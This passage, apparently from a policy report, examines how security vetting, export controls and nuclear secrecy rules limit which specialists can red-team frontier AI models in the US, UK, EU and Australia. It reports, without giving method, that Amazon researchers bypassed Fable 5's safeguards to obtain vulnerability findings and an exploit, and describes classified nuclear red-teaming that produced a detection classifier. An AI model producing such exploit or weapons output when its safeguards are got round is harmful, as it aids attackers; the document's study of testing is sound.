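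Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test, and some require a psychological or medical examination. The U.S. Intelligence Community says the whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average and warns that an existing clearance may not shorten it. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many applicants wait longer than the published averages.

### Moving a clearance between agencies

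Since a new clearance takes so long, the obvious alternative is to hire someone who already has one. Under reciprocity, an agency is generally supposed to accept another agency's clearance. This works very well within the Defense Department, where, according to the Performance Accountability Council, transferring a clearance took an average of 40 days in mid-2019 and one day in every quarter from spring 2022 to early 2026. The average then rose to two days.

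The council doesn't yet publish a comparable figure for moves between departments, which include many of the moves that matter for AI testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the two-day average wouldn't cover a chemist who joined CAISI from an Army laboratory.

GAO's *Federal Workforce*, published in January 2024, reports that 28 of 31 surveyed agencies said the IT systems sometimes lacked information they needed to accept a transfer. Some agencies mistrusted others' vetting. Some had difficulty getting into the classified database that holds intelligence agencies' clearance records because they had limited access to secure facilities. Contractors complained that nobody told them when a transfer had stalled. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the process, replied that sending updates would burden agencies too much.

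The survey can't show how often transfers fail, because GAO did not choose a representative sample and the government lacks reliable data. GAO's July letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), still lists the IT systems and the data among the problems that need urgent attention.

Reciprocity helps least with people who have left government. Under the current reforms, anyone who has been away for more than five years must go through initial vetting again. A weapons inspector who retired in 2019 would join the same queue as the university virologist, even if she once handled the files the developer wants to ask about.

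Hiring people who are already cleared also doesn't increase the supply. Jones still advises employers with an urgent vacancy to do it, and for a single employer this makes sense. If an AI company's contractor recruits a cleared biologist from a defence laboratory, the test may start this month, but the laboratory then has a vacancy that could take eight months to fill.

### What happens to the models in eight months

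METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The average Top Secret case takes 243 days, or about 8 months, so if the trend held, task length would double about 2.2 times while the virologist waited. If models could manage ten-hour tasks when she filled in her form, their successors would manage tasks of about 47 hours by the time she was cleared. A wait of 9 to 12 months at an intelligence agency would allow 2.5 to 3.3 doublings.

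METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so this doesn't mean that models would become 4.7 times better at virology or 4.7 times more dangerous. But at the rate of four releases a year assumed earlier for each developer, two or three new models would come out during her wait, and the model that prompted her application would probably be obsolete. The developer would do better to apply well before it had a particular model to test. The rule against a cache of cleared employees makes that difficult, unless an agency will write a contract that requires a virologist before anyone knows what the model can do.

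## How do British vetting and allied clearances affect AI safety institutes?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire engineers from almost any country for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But they usually can't get Developed Vetting (DV), the clearance for frequent access to top secret material, until they have lived in Britain for ten years. As a result, some can't join classified discussions of their own work. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, avoids this problem by employing only US citizens, which rules out most of the world's engineers.

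### What the British levels involve

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, is the government's main vetting provider. Before vetting starts, the employer checks the recruit's identity, right to work, job history and criminal record. These baseline checks are enough for access to information classified as official, but they aren't a clearance.

The table covers the three main clearances above that baseline. The access rules and checks come from the UK government's *National security vetting*, and the residence periods from the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. The time targets are those in force in early 2024.

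| Clearance | What it allows | Main checks | Recent UK residence usually needed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-terrorist check (CTC) | Work near people or sites at risk, or with information useful to terrorists | Questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5 records | 2 years or more | 25 days |
| Security check (SC) | Regular access to secret material, occasional supervised access to top secret | The same, plus credit and financial history | 2 years or more | 25 days |
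| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to top secret material, any access to top secret codeword material | The same, plus a full financial review, a long interview and interviews with referees | 10 years or more | 95 days |

Codeword material is especially sensitive information that only a named group may read, much like the American compartments. A CTC mainly covers physical access, so an AISI biologist would need at least an SC to read secret files about an old weapons programme.

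The DV interview usually lasts about three hours. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, it covers the applicant's family, finances, foreign travel, past drug use, general political views and hobbies. The financial review also covers finances shared with a partner. DV clearance is reviewed after seven years at most, and SC clearance normally after ten.

As in the United States, an applicant for British clearance needs a sponsor, and the sponsoring authority owns the clearance. A weapons inspector who leaves the Ministry of Defence for an AI company therefore can't take his clearance with him. The company would need a role that requires clearance and an organisation to sponsor it. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) discourages employers from requiring applicants to have an existing clearance, except for urgent short-term posts. In principle,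 that should limit the American practice of filling vacancies with people who already have clearance.

The final decision may rest with UKSV, the department that needs the clearance, or a unit acting for several departments. Until April 2026, a department could overrule a UKSV recommendation. The government suspended this power after the controversy over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The suspension covered the Foreign Office from 17 April and then all departments, pending a review by Sir Adrian Fulford, according to a summary of official correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). While the suspension lasts, AISI's parent department cannot accept the risk of hiring an unusually valuable specialist against UKSV's advice.

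Elected ministers are exempt from security vetting. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* notes that some of them see highly classified information that their officials can read only after intensive vetting. A minister could therefore read a secret assessment of an AI model even if the engineer who tested the model is not allowed to see the assessment.

### How long DV takes

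The newest official figures are more than two years old. On 29 February 2024, UKSV was processing 93.48% of initial DV cases within 95 days and 96% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2024). It was completing only 13.78% of renewals within 95 days, though the minister expected those submitted from April 2024 to meet the target.

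Ministers have since reported only that UKSV meets its targets. When an MP asked in November 2025 for the average time at each vetting level, the answer in Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025) contained no averages. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) records that Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, was asked for the longest wait in the past two years and replied in April 2026 that detailed performance data could prejudice national security.

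UKSV could have met its 2023 target by finishing 85% of cases on time, even if the other 15% of applicants waited a year. A scientist with several foreign addresses is probably more likely than most applicants to be among that 15%. The government regularly reviews the targets with the departments that use the service, and it may have changed them since 2023.

The current backlog isn't public either. The last official count, in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), was 11,700 DV cases in progress in November 2022, down from a peak of 14,600 that June. The 11,700 cases equal about eight months of requests at the average rate since 2018. UKSV's chief later wrote in Civil Service World's *Vetting better* that the service had cleared its backlogs, but the published excerpts of parliamentary answers give no figure to check this against.

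The 2023 investigation shows how quickly the service can fail. In April 2022 UKSV completed just 7% of DV clearances on time. Requests had risen by 57% in 2021–22 as hiring recovered from the pandemic, while the service was short of staff and its old computer system kept breaking down. Some applicants took other jobs while they waited. AISI is particularly at risk of losing applicants this way because its recruits can often earn several times as much at an AI company.

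UKSV recovered partly by putting new applicants ahead of renewals. The average wait for a new DV clearance fell from 177 days in April 2022 to 98 in November, while the average wait for a renewal rose from 190 days to 255. From July 2022 UKSV also extended DV clearances that were due for renewal by 12 months, except in high-risk cases. The National Audit Office found that both UKSV and its customers recognised the security risk of these extensions. In 2024 the government closed a larger programme to modernise the whole system and chose gradual changes instead, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme*.

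If the early 2024 performance has held, most British applicants get DV within 95 days, less than half the 243 days that an American contractor's employee waits on average for a Top Secret clearance. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since 243 days is an average for the whole process and 95 days is a deadline that most cases met. Even 95 days is roughly the gap between two model releases at the rate assumed earlier. Vetting is slow but manageable for specialists who have always lived in Britain, and AISI has a harder problem with those who have lived elsewhere.

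### Who can enter the room at AISI

AISI's careers page says that vetting requirements vary by role and that some roles need none. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, under which Commonwealth citizens, people with settled status and some others can qualify. Technical staff can be of almost any nationality. The leader of the red team described earlier is American, according to The Star.

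The residence periods exist because vetting depends on records. UKSV can check British police files, MI5 files and credit histories, but these contain almost nothing about someone who arrived last year. Under the Cabinet Office's 2018 policy, the periods range from 3 to 10 years, depending on the clearance level, but a lack of residence is not necessarily a bar. Decision makers have to consider which checks are possible, so applicants from countries that readily share records with Britain probably have a better chance of an exception.

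Residence requirements can also be an obstacle for British citizens. A British researcher who has spent the past eight years at a laboratory in California may have fewer recent years of UK residence than a German colleague who came to London as a student. The German colleague would then be better placed on the residence test, though she might still face limits based on nationality.

An engineer who moved to Britain to join AISI at its launch in November 2023 would usually have become eligible for SC clearance in November 2025, but would not reach ten years' residence until November 2033. When the National Audit Office investigated, departments could ask UKSV to prioritise up to 3% of their requests. Faster processing would make little difference to this engineer, who would still lack ten years of British records.

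Suppose she belongs to a team of ten that tests whether models can help someone make a chemical weapon. Two members have DV clearance, three have SC and five have neither. She has no clearance yet. She gets a model to describe an unusual way of making a nerve agent. One of the DV holders, a former weapons inspector, takes her transcript to a secure room and finds that a state programme once tried something similar.

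The inspector can't tell the tester what happened to the programme. He may be able to ask her to test one step in the recipe again, but even that request could reveal too much if that step is the one that mattered. She has to probe the model without knowing what she is looking for, and he has to review each new transcript, so the work stops when he is ill or working on another model.

Information also fails to travel the other way. If officials hold a classified meeting on what the model can do, the two DV holders can attend, but the engineer who best understands its behaviour can't. The officials may hear a secondhand account of how she bypassed the safeguards and have nobody to ask whether the same method would work on the next model. If an agency adds intelligence to her findings, she may not be allowed to read the finished report.

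Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI, told GovInsider that lengthy and restrictive clearance processes can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing technical knowledge in classified settings (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). His account is good evidence that the problem exists, but not of its size, because the article gives no count of the people affected and AISI doesn't publish how many of its staff hold each clearance.

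The split has some exceptions. An SC holder may have occasional, supervised access to top secret material, so an engineer with two years' residence could attend some top secret meetings long before she qualified for DV. In exceptional cases, someone who has passed only the baseline checks can get supervised access to secret material with written authorisation. Neither exception covers top secret codeword material, which always requires DV. Intelligence about foreign weapons programmes probably includes a good deal of this material.

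Wallich also described "Class Approvals", a pilot at AISI that speeds up hiring while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. Quicker job offers help AISI compete with AI companies, but the residence rules still apply once recruits arrive. If the scheme brings in more people from abroad, the share of staff without clearances could grow for a few years. That seems acceptable, because most of the testing described earlier needs no classified information.

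### What an allied clearance is good for

An ally's clearance can sometimes replace a British one. Countries sign agreements to protect each other's classified information, and each appoints a national security authority to apply them. Britain's is the Government Security Group in the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020). The UK government's *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2026) names the authority on each side and defines the "third parties" not bound by it.

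A specialist's home government generally does the vetting and vouches for the result. If an allied agency wants to work with a British chemist, its security authority can send Britain a form asking whether she holds a clearance. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) explains that British officials can then advise on a transfer, if one is possible. If she has no clearance, the ally has to obtain one for her through Britain.

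An existing US clearance could help AISI bring in an American expert on secondment, because American officials can confirm it and Britain may then not need ten years of British records. An American who came straight from a university or an AI company and has never held a clearance would need an American sponsor with a reason to clear her. Her job at a British institute may not give a sponsor that reason.

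A recognised clearance, like any other, gives no access without a need-to-know. The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) applies that rule even to RESTRICTED information, the lowest international level. The country that produced the information usually has to agree before anyone passes it on.

National caveats, which limit a document to citizens of named countries, can exclude even a fully cleared ally. The UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* lists them among the standard additions to a classification. "UK EYES ONLY" keeps a document from American visitors, while the American marking "NOFORN" bars release to foreign nationals and foreign governments. These caveats can raise awkward questions for dual nationals and foreign-born staff, and they remain in force even when an institute hires such staff for their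 technical skill.

### Testing models with the Americans

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and allow transfers of expert staff. According to AISI, they published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the American institute.

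Most of a joint test can go ahead without clearances. A company gives both institutes access to the model, the institutes agree on the questions, and their staff compare unclassified results. The company may insist on confidentiality, and export law can restrict some technical data, but neither requires DV. This work also best fits the remit of CAISI, which leads on unclassified evaluations.

If AISI's former weapons inspector wants to compare a transcript with an American file, Britain can confirm that he has Developed Vetting (DV), but an American agency must still accept that he needs the file. If the file is marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals), the agency would also have to change the marking or prepare a version it can release. A cleared American could read the file for him and report back, but the inspector would then have to rely on a conclusion he can't check.

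A French engineer on the same AISI team would have more trouble getting access. Britain can't vouch for her if it hasn't vetted her, and even if France had vetted her, she couldn't see a document limited to British and American citizens. The American on the red team might not find it easier. He has the right nationality for a NOFORN document, but he would still need a US clearance, and he works for a foreign government.

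Access to the models depends much more on the companies than on clearances. In April 2026 AISI was the only non-American government body to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, as The Star reported. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. No vetting system could have cleared a new specialist in that time, so the institute had to rely on the staff and permissions it already had.

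### Brussels and Canberra

Unlike AISI, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's employment rules generally require EU citizenship, so the office can't recruit as widely as AISI, though its recruits don't have to meet the ten-year British residence test. When a staff member needs a clearance, their home country vets them and the Commission then authorises access.

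A Spanish biologist and an Estonian programmer working together in Brussels could wait for security clearance from different authorities working at different speeds. Access to secret files is probably a larger obstacle. National security remains the responsibility of member states, so records of weapons programmes and intelligence about attackers mostly belong to national agencies, which decide what to share. The AI Office can compel a company to provide information about its model, but it can't compel a French or German intelligence service to help interpret it.

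British information reaches the EU under similar limits. The UK and EU have matched their classification levels, so "TRES SECRET UE" corresponds to "UK TOP SECRET". But the Ministry of Defence's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021) allows British defence information to go to EU institutions only when the ministry endorses a business requirement. A cleared official at the AI Office would need that endorsement to see a British chemical weapons assessment.

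Australia, which opened its own AI security centre in 2026, has a stricter entry rule than Britain but is more open about delays. Its clearances normally require Australian citizenship, so a foreign engineer who would qualify for a British SC after two years might have to become a citizen or get a waiver. AGSVA, the government's vetting agency, publishes average waiting times. Figures updated on 26 November 2026 show that Negative Vetting 1, which gives access to secret material, took an average of 70 days over the previous 12 months, exactly its target, compared with 53 days in the 2025–26 financial year. An Australian manager can see that waits are getting longer and apply earlier. The British government's refusal to publish similar averages looks overcautious when a close intelligence ally does so routinely.

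## How do export controls limit the use of foreign nationals?

An American AI developer can hire foreign specialists who have no security clearance, but export law may still stop them from seeing a test's results. Under the deemed export rule, quoted in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American biologist in San Francisco shows a British colleague a controlled method for making a toxin, the law treats this as an export to Britain.

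Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons, but a scientist who has worked in California for ten years on temporary visas does.

### Which information the rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers them.

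The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) both apply to biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) says that the EAR cover proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin. The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the technical data behind them. Even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how an AI model could help weaponise anthrax may need the State Department's permission.

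Both sets of rules control information based on its content, so a chatbot's answer can be controlled in the same way as an engineer's drawing. The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy organisation, tested public models from four leading US developers with an expert who had done ITAR classification work for the State Department. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that every model produced information that ITAR would probably control, in at least one category of military equipment.

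The institute didn't build anything to check that the answers were correct. It also hasn't disclosed the categories, so readers can't tell whether any of them involved biology or chemistry. The institute asked only straightforward questions. Red-teamers try much harder, so they are more likely to come across controlled information.

### Published science and confidential results

The EAR exclude published information and fundamental research, and the ITAR exclude public-domain information and general scientific principles. An American and a Canadian virologist can therefore discuss a journal article about a dangerous virus without government authorization. Tests based on published laboratory procedures should mostly be exempt too.

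A developer's confidential test results usually don't qualify for the exclusions, which require information to be generally available to the public. A developer that discovers a dangerous shortcut has good reason not to publish it, but keeping it secret can leave it under export control. Describing the test as research doesn't change this if the developer never intended to publish the results.

A model trained entirely on public data can also produce controlled information. It may combine scattered facts into a method that nobody has published, and giving that method to one user in an answer doesn't count as publishing it. ITAR is stricter than the EAR about what counts as public. Material on an open website counts under the EAR, but ITAR lists particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. The same web page could therefore be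 exempt from the EAR and still contain ITAR technical data.

An expert can need several hours to work out which rules apply to a single answer. The hardest cases are answers that go beyond the published literature, where a developer also most needs a specialist's opinion.

### One finding and four colleagues

Suppose a model outputs an unpublished way to improve ricin production, and the developer wants to know whether the method would work. Its San Francisco office has four toxin specialists: one American, one Canadian, one South African and one Chinese. None of the foreign specialists has a green card.

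The American can read the answer without a licence. The Canadian probably can too, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The EAR require no licence for certain biological technologies going to member countries. South Africa and China aren't members, so the developer would probably need one BIS licence for the South African and another for the Chinese national.

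If the finding concerned a way to weaponise anthrax, ITAR might apply instead. ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. The table shows the likely result in each case.

| Specialist | Ricin finding, under the EAR | Anthrax finding, under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| American | No licence | No authorisation |
| Canadian | Usually no licence | Authorisation, a month or more |
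| South African | Usually a licence, a month or more | Authorisation, a month or more |
| Chinese | Usually a licence, a month or more | Policy of denial |

Each deemed export application to BIS covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the information might end up elsewhere. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the developer must keep the employee away from the controlled work until BIS answers. A month's wait is much shorter than the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, but it can still be longer than a test. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days, so a specialist who applied on the first day would probably have missed the whole assessment.

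Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated releases to the same people. A developer that knows it will need its South African toxicologist next year can apply now, which removes much of the delay. But an ITAR authorisation covers specified technical data, and nobody can specify in advance everything a model might output. The developer also can't always tell beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or ITAR. A cautious lawyer might therefore exclude the Canadian from the test as well, even though the ricin finding alone would not have been a reason to.

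Licence Exception GOV allows some EAR releases to foreign government bodies that work with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. A developer might use it to share a finding with a government laboratory, but only for that government's official use. It wouldn't help a developer that wants to employ the laboratory's former director.

The EAR also forbid US persons anywhere in the world to provide unlicensed support that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing shouldn't count as such support, which seems right, but they wanted BIS to say so because a tester could face prison if the government disagreed.

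### Do the rules reduce testing?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls probably limit developers' use of foreign nationals. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and licences can take a month or more, but competition pushes developers to finish testing within weeks. A developer can delay its release, exclude foreign experts, risk breaking the law or narrow the tests so that it doesn't need a licence.

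Excluding foreign nationals means more work for the remaining specialists, even when there are plenty of them. If the ten red-teamers assumed earlier would each spend 16 hours on a model, and the developer leaves out three who are foreign nationals, the other seven must each work about 23 hours to make up the time.

Export controls could plausibly discourage developers from using foreign experts, but there is little evidence that they have changed anyone's behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues don't name a developer that dropped an expert or a test because of export rules. Their example of international expertise is a *Science* paper on weaknesses in DNA screening, by researchers at American, Swiss and British institutions. Switzerland and Britain are both in the Australia Group, so Swiss and British nationals would often need no licence under the EAR. The case that export controls limit the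 use of foreign nationals is much stronger for ITAR, and for experts from countries outside the group.

Khawam and Schnabel also work at the Law Reform Institute, which ran the tests of model outputs, so much of the published case comes from one small group. The best independent support is a complaint from OpenAI, which has first-hand knowledge of the problem but also an obvious interest in lighter regulation.

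Bloomfield and colleagues point out that export law can encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for an illegal export. Civil liability is strict, so the developer could be liable even if it didn't know the model could do this, and even if the user used deceptive prompts to get the information. A developer that tests properly can find the problem and block it before release. However, the same rules make it harder to use some of the people who would do this testing best.

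Companies in other industries use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Just Security recommends adapting these plans for AI developers. A chipmaker can record who opened a restricted file, but a model can generate restricted information on request, so an AI company would need to log prompts and answers. Most employees would need only basic checks, but those who run chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluations would undergo a closer review of their foreign contacts.

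A good plan would probably let a developer include most foreign specialists. But it can't override the ITAR policy of denial, so the developer would probably have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to elicit weapons-related answers, even if they could use the model for other work.

Under California law, an employer that commissions an outside investigative report on an employee must tell the employee the nature and scope of the inquiry and offer a copy, which is awkward if the report concerns possible ties to a foreign intelligence service. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies might offer AI companies. If they help with vetting, they could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation.

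### Requests for an exemption

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked the White House science office to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Lehane (2025) wanted BIS and DDTC to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work, or to confirm that companies didn't need them. Companies could then test with "vetted personnel" without individual licences. Lehane didn't specify in the letter who would vet these personnel or whether any nationalities would still be excluded.

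Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed something narrower: a new EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption. Only approved organisations could use them, and perhaps only for specialists from countries the government considers low-risk. The organisations would have to screen staff, keep records for the government and undergo regular audits. In the meantime, the agencies could publish guidance, set deadlines for answering licence requests and confirm that safety testing doesn't break the rule on assisting weapons development.

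The agencies seem more likely to agree to the narrower version, since it leaves them a way to check what companies do. It would help the Canadian most with ITAR findings. The South African would benefit only if her country were on the list, and the Chinese specialist almost certainly wouldn't benefit.

Neither agency appears to have granted these requests. In July 2026 Just Security was still urging the government to publish a clear framework for foreign employees' access. The main new BIS rule since then, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is described by BIS (2026) as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists changes concerning data centres, chip exports and chip manufacturing, but none concerning safety testing.

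### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly made access much harder. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two levels of safeguards: Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

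An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model anywhere in the world or to release it to any foreign person, including those inside the United States.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the two affected models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

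Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

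The government official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. The letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both concerns may have been genuine, but neither explains why a British or Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic had to lose access.

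On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the block. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

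### What happened to the evaluation staff

The order therefore kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for about two and a half. During that time, the company was training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to stop the technique Amazon had found. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The exemption of 26 June didn't fully solve this because, as worded, it didn't let foreign staff use the version whose safeguards needed repair.

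Anthropic hasn't published how many evaluators lost access or whether any tests stopped. Enough people could evidently keep working to finish the classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It's unclear how much faster the full team would have finished it.

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who would have lost access is probably much lower, because many of them will have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover, and some were Americans who had studied abroad.

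Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Because the order covered every destination, it would presumably also have required a licence for AISI's London staff to continue testing, even those who were American.

### Was the order lawful?

The main legal objection is that using a model remotely isn't an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the agency didn't already have it.

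Critics also questioned the letter's legal grounds. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, yet the order covered every foreign person in the world. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the EAR exclude software already in wide circulation, which might have given Anthropic another defence.

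Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He argued that is-informed letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

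Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell what evidence justified cutting off foreign users. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June. Anthropic also found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

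Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, though contested. He noted that the EAR might cover some of a model's answers even if they don't cover access to the model. If a court ruled that remote access isn't an export, ordinary foreign customers would be much safer from another such order. But a foreign evaluator who gets a model to explain how to produce a controlled toxin may still receive controlled information, and her employer may need a licence.

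Kessler also said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route for releasing frontier models. Another letter could therefore remove foreign evaluators from a test overnight. Developers can guard against this by making sure at least one US citizen or green-card holder can run each important test. For a rare specialism, that may mean finding a second expert even though the developer already has a good foreign one.

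## How do nuclear weapons specialists test AI models?

Most people who know whether a nuclear bomb design would work learned it inside a government weapons programme, and the law stops them from telling anyone outside it. An AI developer therefore can't solve its testing problem by hiring one more expert. It has to take its model to these specialists, who test it in a secure environment and report back as much as they are allowed to.

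### Why nobody can hand over the answer key

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the legal category of Restricted Data, and the 1954 Act of the same name kept it in revised form. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it, whereas most government information stays open until an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies even to something a Princeton undergraduate works out independently.

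OpenAI could ask scientists to write biology questions with the correct answers beside them. But the answer to a nuclear weapons question hard enough to be worth asking is probably Restricted Data, which isn't allowed on an unapproved computer such as a company laptop. Most of the developer's staff don't know the answer, and a former weapons designer who does isn't allowed to write it down for them.

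Marking the model's answers is no easier because even a yes or no can reveal a secret, as with the retired weapons chemist described earlier. Suppose a model suggests eight solutions to a design problem and only one works. If each yes-or-no reply from an expert rules out half of the remaining solutions, three replies identify the one that works. A weapons designer therefore can't work as an ordinary consultant who reads transcripts and says which ones are worrying.

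Developers must also consider their own liability. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would hold a developer liable if its model gave out bomb instructions, even if the model had assembled them from public sources.

Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which the Energy Department sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the writer, had drawn on interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. But the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the argument. "High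 chance" seems too strong for a theory with so little case law, though a cautious company lawyer might not want to test it.

### From secret testing to a classifier

In the best-documented tests, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's models. The tests began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. A pilot programme, due to run until February 2025, also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amazon's cloud computing business helped prepare the models for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

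That environment allows realistic tests because an NNSA specialist can ask a question that would itself reveal a secret, then compare the reply with what she knows. Anthropic's uncleared staff presumably can't read these conversations. The company disclosed none of the pilot's findings, so outsiders don't know whether either model produced information that would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

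After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read it. This was the important step because it let people without the specialists' access use some of their judgement.

Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. They tested it on example prompts from NNSA and on others they generated in the same style, because they couldn't use NNSA's secrets and didn't want to give NNSA their users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

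The classifier was already monitoring some Claude traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025. In preliminary tests, it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

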